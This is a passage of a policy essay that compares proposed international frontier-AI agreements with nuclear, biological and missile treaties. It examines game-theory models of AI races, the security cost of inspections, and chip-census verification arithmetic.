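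Inspection made some governments uneasy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspection would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. For two decades the inspectors looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though states can decline to sign it. An AI agreement that relied on inspecting declared data centres could likewise miss secret work done elsewhere.

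More than 190 countries have signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and none has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. More than thirty states have explored getting nuclear weapons, and nine now have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

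The ninth is North Korea, which joined the NPT in 1985. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspicious sites, but reversed the decision just before it took effect. It withdrew in 2003, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Article X of the treaty requires a withdrawing country to give three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea claimed that it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. Many members still reject the withdrawal as invalid, but their objections didn't stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006. CSIS's claim about safeguards is therefore true but a little generous, because North Korea developed much of the necessary technology while it was a member.

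### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 parties and no verification body. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action against itself. The United States gave up little by joining. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear arms.

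The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but couldn't prove it. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and the convention gave them no way to check.

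From 1995 to 2001 the members negotiated over an inspection protocol. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would expose biodefence work and company secrets without catching determined cheats. Finke reports that the United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, and that Russia accuses the United States of the same. No member has ever withdrawn, but this is weak evidence of compliance, because a government that wants biological weapons can pursue them more quietly as a member than by announcing its departure.

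### Missile treaties between near-equals

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles only after they found a way to count them. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze with extensive inspections, because Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. By the early 1970s it was putting its missiles in underground silos that looked nothing like its space launch sites, so the United States could do without inspectors on the ground. The first agreement limiting strategic arms followed in 1972. Two later treaties, START (1991) and New START (2010), added inspections and regular exchanges of data, and New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. By accepting these limits, each government also limited its rival and got a much better picture of its rival's forces.

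The two governments also agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to restrict defences against long-range missiles. The treaty is an interesting precedent for AI because, as Finke notes, it limited future technology as well as existing weapons and required each side to forgo a possible military advantage. It lasted thirty years, until President George W. Bush withdrew the United States on the grounds that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". Russia had not broken the treaty, and the threat Bush cited came from outside it. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could end in the same way if a third country made rapid progress.

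Each of these treaties allows a party to leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but they differ in how long they last and how much notice a party must give.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice of withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 25 years, then extended indefinitely in 1995 | 3 months | North Korea left in 2003; many members dispute this |
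| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| START | 15 years, with extensions of 5 years | 6 months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 years | 3 months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

Russia suspended New START a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, without using the treaty's withdrawal clause. It accused the United States of non-compliance and stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges, but said it would still respect the numerical limits. The United States could then no longer check that promise with its own inspectors. Evidently, a government can stop cooperating with verification long before it formally leaves a treaty.

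New START was the last nuclear arms pact between the United States and Russia. Trump wanted a successor that included China. Beijing has less reason to accept limits, because it has somewhat more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, Daily Sabah reports. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a "peace declaration". They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

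Mahmood's claim that arms control has succeeded only between equals fits the missile treaties well. Washington and Moscow agreed to caps when their arsenals were roughly comparable, and China, whose arsenal is far smaller, refuses to join such treaties. The NPT is a counterexample, since most of the world accepted permanent inequality under it. But those countries were pressured to join and received technology and protection in return. Most also had no realistic prospect of overtaking the United States, whereas China has one in AI, or believes it has.

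### What the statistics can tell

Statistical studies of the NPT try to estimate what states would have done without the treaty, which case histories can't show. A typical study treats each country in each year as one observation, records whether the country belonged to the treaty and whether it was seeking nuclear weapons, and adjusts for other influences, such as a hostile neighbour or access to nuclear technology. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tabulated thirteen quantitative studies. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

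Fuhrmann and Lupu's analysis tried to adjust for differences in how willing states were to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, one reason the treaty's supporters give is that it provides states with information about what their neighbours are doing. States have less need of a bomb when they know their neighbours aren't building one.

This adjustment was necessary because governments choose whether to join, a problem statisticians call selection. A government that doesn't want the bomb loses little by promising not to build it. South Africa, for example, built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and then joined the NPT in 1991. In the data its membership coincides with the absence of a weapons programme, but the decision to disarm came first. The bias can also run the other way. If the United States presses a country to join because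 it suspects a weapons programme there, the members will include some of the states most tempted to build the bomb, and the treaty will look less effective than it is.

Better methods can reduce this problem but are unlikely to remove it. Ideally, a researcher would compare countries that wanted the bomb equally and differed only in whether they had joined the treaty. Hardly any such pairs exist, because nearly every country is a member and the few outsiders mostly stayed out to keep the option of building one. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so classifying one or two cases differently can change a result. CSIS asks whether anyone can identify the treaty's effect from such data at all. The evidence leans towards some effect, but putting a number on it would be rash.

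*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence on treaties in general. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. They then pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis. They found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended, though they also make an exception for treaties with enforcement mechanisms.

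The finding about enforcement is relevant to AI agreements because MIRI and the AI Futures Project both propose severe penalties. But selection complicates this finding too, since governments may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply. Adding penalties to a treaty they resent might then only keep them from signing. The general result also doesn't settle much about arms control, because an average over treaties on many subjects may hide large differences between them. *Our WMD treaties are working*, a review of agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, concludes that these agreements have curbed the weapons' spread and use, some more than others. The review relies on individual cases, so it can't rule out other causes of the restraint.

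### How far the nuclear analogy reaches

Several features of nuclear technology made it easier to reach the bargain in the NPT, a treaty that supporters of an AI agreement often cite. One is the gap between the civilian product and the weapon. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, whereas a modern uranium bomb uses material enriched to around 90%. A country can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons, although a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons. General-purpose AI has no comparable gap, because the programming skill that customers pay for also helps hackers and speeds up AI research. A limit on development therefore takes away part of the product. Under an AI version of the NPT's Article IV, the parties could share only models below the limit, and a lower limit would make that offer less valuable.

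Frontier AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. In 1946 Congress gave the American government a monopoly on the material for bombs, so Baruch was largely offering to give up things his own government controlled. Frontier AI in the United States belongs to companies, whose owners can lobby against a treaty before ratification and against domestic law afterwards. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better precedent on this point. It opens ordinary chemical plants to international inspection, but the industry pressed for limits to protect its trade secrets, and this shaped what inspectors were allowed to see.

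The material requirements for nuclear weapons, which matter most for control, have also changed slowly. A bomb still needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, as it did in 1945, so the NPT's main prohibition has lasted more than fifty years without amendment. A FLOP ceiling would become outdated much faster. The START negotiations lasted from 1982 to 1991, and at the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI expects, a ceiling set at the beginning of such talks would be useless by the end. Miailhe hopes to repeat the sequence of the ozone treaties, but Finke points out that binding limits on ozone-depleting substances could wait because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, and thinks an AI agreement would need restrictions from its first day.

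The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on copying. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material for every bomb, while someone who steals model weights needs only rented chips. Biology is closer to AI here, because pathogens multiply and laboratories can order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that unregulated suppliers anywhere could become safe havens for buyers who want to avoid screening. The NPT has remained useful with four nuclear-armed states outside it, but an AI agreement might not survive even one country publishing the weights of a forbidden model, although running that model on a large scale would still require many chips.

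Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because both come from a small number of very expensive plants that are hard to build in secret. But enriched uranium has few legitimate users, while chip companies sell to thousands of customers who mostly use the chips for harmless purposes. Inspectors can also identify enriched uranium by its radiation, whereas finding a chip gives them little information about how it has been used. Even with a complete register of chips, inspectors would therefore have more left to check than with a complete register of enriched uranium.

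A chokepoint may also not last as long as its holders expect. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy up the world's uranium ore, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. It took four, helped by spies and by ore from Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. Uranium was also much more common than Groves had believed. Advanced chip factories are harder to replace than a mine, and China has spent years trying, but it has the same reason to continue that Stalin had.

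## Formal models: when a state gains by joining, and how inducements change the answer

Stalin expected to do better outside the Baruch Plan, while many states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little to gain by staying out. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes the comparison between joining and staying out explicit. A modeller gives each government a payoff for each outcome and then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no government would gain by changing only its own.

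### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Sceptics of an AI agreement often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that came out of the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Police question two partners in crime separately. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they stayed silent than if they betrayed each other.

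Suppose two states can each limit AI development or race. If both limit development, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing therefore gives a state a higher payoff whether its rival limits development (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both states race, although both would prefer that neither did.

If the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because a hurried victory is likely to end in disaster, each state wants to hold back as long as the other does, but still wants to race if the other races. Theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Two governments can get stuck racing, the worse outcome for both, merely because each doubts that the other will hold back.

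In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to change what each side wants, through penalties or rewards. In an assurance game, both sides already want the agreement and mostly need good evidence that the other is complying. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma without checking whether racing is the better choice against a rival that has stopped.

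Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state that puts survival first should prefer mutual restraint to a race for superintelligence. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if both governments believe that, the one behind has a strong motive to attack before it is too late, and the one ahead has a strong motive to neglect the risk of losing control. The assumptions that make the race look necessary therefore also make it very dangerous. This reasoning won't persuade a government that thinks it can win quickly and keep control of what it builds, because its payoff from racing alone is still 4.

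*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models two countries that choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, both are likely to speed up. If the perceived costs are larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence, so it compares a fast race with a slower one and is of little use for assessing a treaty under which nobody builds it. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds shared risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these could create conditions for nonproliferation.

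### Racing to the precipice

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a team can improve its chance of winning only by making a disaster more likely if it wins. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing, and at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

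In one simple case, capabilities range from 0 to 1, and two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero. This is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technology, merging projects and building trust between nations.

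The model's most surprising result is that the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when the same two hostile teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety as much as it must to stay in front. For example, a team with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. A team with a larger known lead can take more care and still stay ahead, so close races are the most dangerous.

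This result seems to count against inspection, since inspectors would tell each side exactly how close the other is, but it comes from a model in which teams choose once and can't respond to what a rival does next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment and reaches the opposite conclusion. When a firm can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. An arms treaty is closer to this second model, because the parties watch each other for years and can respond to a violation. The earlier result still matters for governments that learn about each other's progress without an agreement.

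In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms only race. When it is high, holding back is an equilibrium but racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so firms in the same situation might race or hold back. Patience and faster safety research both favour restraint. The players are profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might carry over to the United States and China. A president who faces an election in two years may be less patient than the model's firms.

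### When joining is worth more than racing

A model by Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees (devices in or beside chips that prove or enforce how the chips are used), deals directly with compliance. Two powers have an agreement, and each must decide whether to cheat secretly. Once one side catches the other, the agreement collapses into an unrestricted race. Staying in is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth V, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the probability that the first cheat wins a race that doesn't, then cheating is worth

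V × (1 − p) × w

and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1. Fast detection lowers w towards one half, because the rival can join the race almost at once.

With V = 1.5 and p = 10%, Aarne and Petrie find that cheating benefits only a state that has at least a 74% chance of winning. They think good verification could keep the chance below that. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might value victory at 2 to 10, while one that cared only about keeping what it has might value it at close to 1.

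The same formula can describe the decision to join, with w now the chance of winning from the present position. The numbers below are invented, not Aarne and Petrie's. Suppose victory is worth 2, joining is worth 1, and the leading state has an 80% chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28, so the leader stays out. At a 40% risk, it is worth 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the leader joins. The leader's decision changes at a risk of 37.5%. A follower with the remaining 20% chance of winning would get only 0.32 from racing at a 20% risk, so it would accept terms that the leader rejects.

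The last two columns of the table relax the model's assumption that losing to a human rival is as bad as being destroyed by AI. Aarne and Petrie concede that a government would probably prefer losing to a rival, and that allowing for this makes racing more tempting. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the leader prefers to race even at a 40% risk.

| Risk of catastrophe | Leader races, defeat worth 0 | Follower races, defeat worth 0 | Leader races, defeat worth 0.5 | Follower races, defeat worth 0.5 |
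|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.44 | 0.36 | 1.53 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.48 |

*Joining is worth 1 to each state in every row.*

Aarne and Petrie also state that cooperation is stable, whatever the odds of winning, once the risk of catastrophe, p, exceeds 1/V, where V is the value of victory. But their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/V. The two thresholds are equal when V is 2, but when V is 4, the published threshold is 25% and the correct one is 75%. Anyone using the published version would therefore greatly overestimate how stable cooperation is among governments that badly want to win.

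### Does a lead make a state more cautious?

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state with a lead is less willing to join because it has more to gain by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds nearly the opposite. In its model, two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which carries none. The harm from a catastrophe can also be much larger than the benefit of winning.

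Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and small advantages usually decide the race. Under the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Below that ratio, both states race. Above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. Between these thresholds, the states are in an assurance game, so the outcome depends largely on whether each trusts the other to pause. If the result of the race is twice as uncertain, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners improves a state's chance of victory by less.

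The best strategies change when one state has a clear lead. If that state has an 88% chance of winning when both choose the same course, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. It will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to accept extra danger. The laggard does best to race, because taking risks is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion.

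The two models reach different conclusions because restraint means something different in each. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses is still in the race. In the example above, the front-runner wins about 62% of the time even if it pauses and its rival doesn't. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state that joins gives up victory and receives the same payoff as everyone else. A leading state might therefore accept a pause that freezes its lead but refuse an equal ceiling that lets others catch up. Both draft agreements are closer to the ceiling. MIRI's ceiling is so low that both powers have already passed it, and Plan A would have companies publish the research that keeps them ahead.

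This partly supports the United States' reported wish for a two-year lead before it talks to China. A lead could reduce what the United States would give up by slowing down. But it would also make equal terms less attractive to the United States and give China, which would be behind, more reason to take risks.

### The numbers are assumptions

All these results depend on payoffs and probabilities that nobody has measured. Aarne and Petrie's 10% risk draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They double the 5% to estimate the risk without international coordination. Roussel and colleagues get their 15% from similar surveys. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models how a pause holds up as computing power grows, uses 75% for a full-speed race, taken from the AI Futures Project's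 scenario. The three figures don't describe quite the same event, but putting each into the example above gives the leader 1.44, 1.36 and 0.40 for racing, so the choice of source decides whether the leader signs.

Surveys at least record what researchers think. It is harder to find out how much a government values victory, because it has reasons to misstate this when bargaining. A leader who wants concessions will sound confident of winning and relaxed about the danger, whatever he believes.

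Governments may also disagree about the risk. If officials in Beijing put it at 40% and officials in Washington put it at 20%, showing each side that the other is complying won't persuade Washington to join. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as a fact known to both players, and leave differing beliefs for later work. They argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 onwards. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but gives little indication of how a president weighs it against falling behind. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

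Treating a country as a single player also hides competing interests within it. Frontier AI companies would bear much of the burden of an agreement, while everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. A deal that is good for a country can still fail because the losers are better organised. Models are most useful for showing what someone must believe to reach a conclusion. For instance, a person who says that no leader would sign must believe that victory is very valuable, that the risk is small, or that nobody can make joining more attractive.

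### Rewards for joining and penalties for staying out

Each proposed inducement changes one term in the example, where the leader gets 1.28 from racing at a 20% risk and 1 from joining.

**Chips for members only.** MIRI's draft would let members buy chips from each other and restrict sales to everyone else, which reduces an outsider's chance of winning. If it cut the leader's chance from 80% to 60%, racing would be worth 0.96 and the leader would join. But the actual leader is the United States, which designs most of the chips and has great influence over the countries that make them. China is more exposed, but it makes some chips and has obtained others through smugglers. Exclusion would also give it another reason to build its own supply. A member could also stock up and then leave, because nobody can easily take back chips already in its data centres.

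**Shared benefits.** Plan A offers members a share of computing power and robot production, which raises the value of joining. In the example, a rise from 1 to 1.3 would be enough. The benefits must go only to members. If a state expects to enjoy the winner's medicines and cheap goods even if it loses, losing is less bad, which makes racing more attractive to both leader and follower, as the table shows. Armstrong and colleagues find that sharing makes a race safer, but they model teams that will race in any case. Access to capable AI is also often the most valuable benefit a member could receive, and an agreement with transfer limits exists partly to restrict that access.

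**Side payments.** Aarne and Petrie suggest that a follower could offer concessions to a leader that isn't interested. At a 20% risk, the leader needs a little more than 0.28 to make joining worthwhile. The follower gets 1 from an agreement and 0.32 without one, so it could give up that much and still be far better off. Such a bargain is possible whenever the two states' payoffs from racing add up to less than the 2 they share by cooperating. If victory is worth 3 and the risk is 20%, the racing payoffs add up to 2.4, so no transfer between the states can make both prefer the agreement.

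Real concessions are harder to arrange than this arithmetic implies. China would have to offer something the United States values, such as better terms of trade, and its leaders would have to explain at home why they were rewarding a rival for stopping. If China granted everything at once, the United States could accept the concessions and withdraw later. Granting them in stages would help, because the United States would lose the remaining ones by withdrawing.

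**Security guarantees.** MIRI's draft offers security benefits to states that join, as the United States did for West Germany and Japan under the NPT, and Aarne and Petrie discuss guarantees of sovereignty and of the balance of power. Such guarantees make joining more valuable to a state that fears what others will do with AI. They suit American allies and small countries best. Neither the United States nor China has a protector strong enough to defend it against the other. A state would most need a guarantee from a country with a large lead in AI if that country built superintelligence in breach of the agreement, but the country could then ignore its other promises too.

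**Trade sanctions and certification.** *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies or projects, meet international regulatory standards. A country whose rules were too lax or not enforced would be shut out of valuable trade relationships, as GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains. To pressure such countries, *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes that states ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. States could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

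The proposal is modeled on existing bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. It has one practical advantage over international inspectors: each country's own regulator would deal with its companies, so fewer secrets would cross borders. The import ban looks much weaker, because once ordinary firms use AI to write software, design parts and plan deliveries, customs officers would struggle to find goods made without it. An aviation authority can ground a foreign airline's aircraft without doing much harm to its own country's economy, but a country that shut out Chinese or American goods would hurt itself badly. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, while the most worrying violation would be a secret government project. Certification might work well for bringing thirty medium-sized countries up to a common standard, but it is unlikely to sway China or the United States,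 the two countries that matter most.

Most of these measures work best on followers, who in Aarne and Petrie's model already have good reason to join. Side payments are the exception because they target the leader. Sanctions could hurt the leader too, but only if many countries imposed them together and accepted the losses. Inducements therefore seem better suited to extending an agreement between Washington and Beijing to other countries than to creating one. The hardest case is a follower like China that expects to catch up, since it may think its chance of winning is well above 20%.

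### Inspection as a threat

The means of checking compliance can prevent an agreement that both sides would gain from and want to keep. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states rarely agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer arms, which would save both sides the resources they waste on military competition. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because it doesn't explain why states so often refuse to let the other side inspect until it is satisfied.

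Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also sees where the buildings are, how well troops guard them and what else is there. In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating likely to be discovered, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If deterrence requires more access than is safe for the monitored state, no agreement can work, however much both states would gain from one.

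The model implies that the two states could always make a deal if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, even if a cheat could quickly gain a decisive weapon and the other side could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower side would learn of a violation the moment it began, so it would be no worse off than if it had never signed. Both states would also save the cost of an arms race.

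Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The obstruction made other governments suspect hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The powers did agree to limit the building of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. The same explanation fits the missile agreements of the 1970s, when the United States could watch Soviet silos without sending inspectors.

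According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the problem has affected some very large rivalries, but not how many agreements would have succeeded without it. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, such as when hawks reject any treaty they consider too weak. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can demand impossible levels of inspection only because the levels acceptable to both sides are so low.

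For AI, how severe the trade-off is would depend on what an agreement limited and what else was kept in the same place. A frontier data centre may hold model weights, unpublished algorithms, customers' data and military work on the same machines. An inspector with full access could learn enough to help a rival state catch up, or to help its air force or hackers attack the site. Both MIRI's draft and Plan A deliberately increase this vulnerability by gathering chips in known places where the other side could disable them.

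Two of Coe and Vaynman's criteria suggest that inspection would be harder for China to accept than for the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less threatening in a country with a free press, where private companies own the sites, and more threatening in one where the government conceals much of public life and the military runs the sites. American companies would still object strongly to showing rivals their algorithms, and the difference between the two countries would shrink if the American government brought frontier AI into secure military sites.

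Their argument also assumes that enough access can reveal any violation, which is reasonable for missiles and enrichment plants but doubtful for research into better algorithms. A government might admit inspectors everywhere, accept all the risk to its security, and still fail to convince a suspicious rival. Gan finds that cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains, but he counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the security risk. Including that risk would make his condition harder to meet.

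The trade-off is mildest for limits that outsiders can check from a distance. A cap on very large training sites is somewhat like the old limits on warships, since satellites can find the buildings. MIRI's limit of 16 undeclared chips is at the other extreme, because inspectors searching for clusters that small might have to enter almost any office, laboratory or barracks in the country.

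## Engineering studies: checking chips and training runs

Many objections to inspection would weaken if inspectors could check compliance with a limit while learning little else. Since 2023, a small group of engineers and policy researchers has tried to design such checks for AI. Much of this work builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards, having them log their work, and re-running parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match.

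Suppose a treaty caps the number of operations in any one training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into four parts: confirming that the declared runs took place as described, that those runs obeyed the cap, that the declared chips were not used for any other large job during that time, and that the country has no large undeclared stock of chips. A country that cheats will target the weakest check, so all four need to be reliable.

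### Declaring and counting the chips

Each party begins by declaring how many AI chips it has, who owns them and where they are. Inspectors then visit the sites, check that a random sample of the chips is there, and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), estimates that governments could set up a registry of owners and locations in less than a year.

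New chips are relatively easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through packaging to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would work with today's supply chain, because governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't track, and nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

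Chips already in use are harder to check, since companies have sold millions of them and no central record exists. Inspectors would have to compare each declaration with the manufacturers' production and sales records. Epoch AI, an outside research group, has tried something similar without any government's help. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China, which left 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify many of these too, but about a million chips would still be unidentified. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it had looked only for large sites.

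Even honest declarations don't match sales records exactly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that manufacturers record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The chips can then take weeks or months to begin running in a data centre. Epoch AI's ownership estimates also leave out smuggled chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power during a pause in Nvidia's official exports, at least by the chips' rated speed. Inspectors would therefore need Chinese companies' records as well as American ones.

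Aarne and Petrie still expect a census to reach most chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold the great majority and export rules already require them to keep records. Ownership has also become more concentrated, with the five largest owners' share rising from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Aarne and Petrie accept that no census could prove that a government had no secret data centre, because the government could press its own companies to falsify their records.

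### What a small error could train

The accuracy needed in the count depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a firm cap on training compute. MIRI's is the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Another proposal sets the cap at 10²⁵, and two others, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, set it at 10²⁷.

Take a country whose chips have the computing power of two million H100s, which is close to outside estimates for China. Assume again that an H100 in training achieves 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, each chip could perform

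10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.26 × 10²² FLOP

The table multiplies this by the number of chips that inspectors have failed to find.

| Share of the stock missing | H100-equivalents missing | FLOP they could perform in a year | Relative to a ceiling of 10²⁴ | Relative to a ceiling of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25 times | one-fortieth |
| 1% | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 250 times | a quarter |
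| 5% | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 times | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 200,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2,500 times | 2.5 times |

With a ceiling of 10²⁷, inspectors would have to miss about 79,000 chips, almost 4% of the stock, for the missed chips to be able to break the limit within a year. With MIRI's ceiling, 79 chips would be enough, or 0.004% of the stock. (If chips run as efficiently as MIRI assumes, the number falls to 32.) A census of two million chips is unlikely to be that accurate. A 1% error would leave enough uncounted chips to train DeepSeek-V3 about 80 times in a year.

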